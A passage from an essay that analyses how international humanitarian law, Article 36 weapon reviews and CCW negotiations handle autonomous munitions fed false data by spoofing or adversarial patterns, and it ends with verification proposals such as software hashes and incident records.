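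*Perfidy* is a narrower kind of deception. It means leading an adversary to believe that someone has legal protection, or that the adversary must respect such protection, while intending to betray that belief. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy.

Suppose A programs its munitions to avoid anything transmitting the radio signal of a medical transport. B makes an armoured vehicle transmit that signal, the munition flies past, and the vehicle's crew then drives up to A's troops and kills several. B has probably committed perfidy. If B had used the signal only to protect the vehicle from the munition and had harmed nobody, it would not have been perfidy under Article 37, though the Protocol separately bans misuse of medical signals and emblems.

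A's people chose to respect medical transports and wrote that choice into the software, so B arguably betrayed their confidence by deceiving it, even if a computer has no confidence of its own. If deceiving the software did not count as a betrayal, ambulances would lose some protection when weapons were automated, because A would soon stop trusting the signal.

An untargeted adversarial pattern that makes software label an armoured vehicle "other" works like camouflage. A targeted one that makes the software label it "ambulance" or "civilian bus" feigns protected status, and B would commit perfidy if it exploited the label to kill A's soldiers. The two patterns could look almost the same to a person, so investigators would need to know what B was trying to achieve and perhaps also how A's model classified the vehicle.

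B could also do the reverse and make a civilian bus look like a target so that A's munition wastes its warhead. This would be unlawful because B would be deliberately exposing civilians to attack, though it would not be perfidy, because it hides legal protection instead of faking it.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself, and no outside body checks the answer. The Protocol does not specify any tests or require the state to publish the results. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

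Lawyers can disagree about whether a review must cover false data. The better reading is that a review covers the conditions in which the state expects to use the weapon. If those include spoofing on most nights, a test with perfect satellite reception does not represent normal use. Lawyers who prefer a narrower reading can cite the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which explains that a state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, because almost any weapon can be misused. On that reading, spoofing is something the enemy does to the weapon and falls outside the review.

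A munition does not become illegal because someone can spoof it, or most satellite-guided weapons would be illegal. The review should instead establish where the munition goes when its inputs are false, and set limits on its use accordingly. For the imaginary munition, it would have to cover at least these matters:

- **Position.** Testers would supply sudden jumps, slow drifts and fixed false locations, and record where the munition came down as well as whether it missed.
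- **Recognition.** They would show the software decoys, altered friendly vehicles and protected vehicles.
- **Commands and stored data.** They would check whether the munition rejects unauthenticated orders and whether the crew would notice altered coordinates.
- **Response to doubt.** They would test what the munition does after it detects a problem, including whether a return home could bring it down on its own side.

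They would also need to combine these conditions, because a search area that false signals have shifted can make correct recognition dangerous.

The number of tests a state needs depends on how much certainty it wants. If a munition passes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, the state can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 such trials, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each trial uses up a munition, states can afford this many mainly in simulation. The result holds only for the kinds of false data used in the trials, and an adversary will look for others, so even a careful review can't eliminate the unforeseeable failures that UNIDIR describes.

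An approval can also become outdated quickly when drones are updated as often as Russia's are, because a new antenna or navigation program may change where a deceived drone lands. If a full review takes a year, the military must either delay the upgrade or cut the review short. A practical compromise is to repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect, plus a fixed set that every version must pass.

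### What the principle, the directive and the draft text contain

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all the treaty's parties. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". Diplomatic texts rarely name the problem so directly, but the principle is not binding, and a state could satisfy it by considering safeguards without adopting any.

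The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, lists spoofing, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure. It requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for further input.

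That last rule will not stop a munition outside its area if false position data leads it to calculate that it is inside. The directive is also national policy, which the department can change. It allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior-level review in urgent cases, but not the legal review.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of its draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems, mentions neither spoofing nor cyber-security, but several of its provisions would still apply to false data. It would forbid using a weapon whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also calls for realistic simulations, limits on area and duration, a means of deactivating the weapon in time, and new reviews after changes that significantly affect the weapon's expected effects. It would require states to have effective internal procedures for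 investigating possible violations.

The area limit has the same weakness as the US rule. Deactivation is more useful if a person can order it based on other information, such as radar tracks or the munition's video.

A draft from July 2026 would have gone further on testing. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required evaluation in realistic and variable environments, and adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations saw parts of the paragraph with these requirements as going beyond agreed legal language. He had reworded it to say more precisely what the concepts meant. Austria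 and Brazil regretted that he had also dropped a paragraph on manufacture and other issues.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Its definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this wording is looser than that of earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. A sensor elsewhere in a network might now count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute to targeting, and might then need an Article 36 review.

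Sari treats this breadth as a possible problem, but it would help with false data. A review of the whole combination might find a fault that a review of the munition alone would miss, such as a scouting drone passing on wrong coordinates.

In another respect the definition is too narrow for this subject. A drone that dives at coordinates a person chose before launch does not select its own target, so the definition probably excludes it. The traditional Shahed works this way, and so, probably, do most of the other drones known to have gone astray in the war. The US directive is broader, because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons that engage targets an operator has selected. Unless states widen the definition, even a strong treaty based on it might leave out most of the weapons that spoofing has sent astray so far, and only the general law of war would apply to them.

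### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Instead, it gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide later whether to make it binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

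The dispute was over a few words in a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the proposal had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" had appeared in the text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold openly criticizes the result, but JURIST confirms the essentials, including opposition from both Russia and the United States.

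The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block any decision. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward and pointed out that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

For false data, the immediate effect is small because no state acquired a new duty to test its weapons against spoofing. The group could still add such a duty, since its mandate leaves the content open, but Russia and the United States can each veto it.

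### A treaty, existing law or better engineering

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the conference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Support for using the GGE's text as the starting point had also grown. Brazil spoke for 42 supporting countries in September 2025, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

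Supporters of common rules argue that existing law was not written for machines that select targets, and that each country will otherwise interpret it differently. Some of their proposals would help only a little against deception. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Software that looks only for tanks is less likely to attack a person or a bus, but a false position could still move the area it searches.

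The demand to turn tests and reviews into obligations is more useful. The December draft introduced its section on these measures with the word "should". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete wording that treats the measures as additional to legal obligations, because it wants the whole section in a binding instrument.

Russia considers the existing law sufficient. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, a Russian delegate says that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The United States also opposed a treaty mandate and preferred voluntary norms. China was less clearly on either side, supporting the development of rules within the CCW but wanting a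 mandate acceptable to everyone.

The argument from existing law is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution can resolve much of the case of A, B and C without mentioning autonomy. But they apply to what a commander could reasonably expect, and if a state never tests its munitions under spoofing, its commanders may truthfully claim not to know what would happen. A specific duty to test would remove that excuse.

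Technical safeguards appeal to states in both camps. Armenia welcomed provisions on reliability and bias at the GGE, but also wanted the report to address the risk of weapons passing into the wrong hands. Directive 3000.09 shows that a government can oppose a treaty and still require detailed tests of its own weapons. Engineers can also improve a receiver faster than diplomats can agree on wording. But an engineering standard with no legal force works best for states that would have adopted the safeguards without it. Safeguards add expense and weight, so a state short of munitions may leave them out, and an adversary or neighbour has no way of knowing whether it has.

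The three approaches are compatible. A treaty could require tests against false data, existing law could determine who is responsible when a munition still goes astray, and military engineers could choose the methods. The main disagreement is over whether other states should have any right to an answer.

### Checking what nobody wants to show

States have good reasons to keep test results secret. An adversary who read that a munition rejects sudden jumps but accepts slow drifts would know what to try. Even a bare "fail" under one heading would help the adversary. The December draft therefore encourages only a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

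Inspectors might learn enough without seeing the software. They could agree on a large set of test conditions with the host state, choose some at random on the day, and watch the host fly unarmed munitions on its own range. They would record only whether each munition came down inside an agreed safe area. The Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" is a partial model, since it lets an inspected state shield sensitive equipment while inspectors carry out their checks.

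Software is much easier to change than a chemical plant, so a state could load a safe program for the inspection and a different one for war. One remedy is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the program from the hash. The state would deposit the hash of the tested version, and inspectors could later compare it with the hashes of the software in its stored weapons.

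Inspectors would not have to check every munition. If 10 out of 100 contain different software, a random check of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors can read the software each munition actually runs, rather than a decoy copy, and that the state has declared all its stores. Frequent upgrades add to the difficulty, because each one produces a new hash and requires new tests. Few states would accept such inspections during a war, when they would matter most.

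Checks after an incident are more realistic. A munition with a radio link could send back its reported position, its camera images and the orders it received. Each record could carry a time and an authentication code, so that any alteration could be detected. The launching state could keep the records sealed and release only those from a flight under investigation. If it withheld those too, an investigator could draw conclusions from the refusal, as the court did from the circumstances in the Corfu Channel case.

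B's conduct is easier to monitor than A's software, because false signals have to reach other people's receivers to work. Neighbouring states can record when a transmission starts, what position it gives and roughly where it comes from. ICAO's council reached its finding against Russia without access to Russian equipment. A permanent network of receivers on several states' territory could show that false signals pushed aircraft toward the same border night after night. This evidence would make it much harder for the operators' government to claim it did not know, though it could not show what the operators intended.
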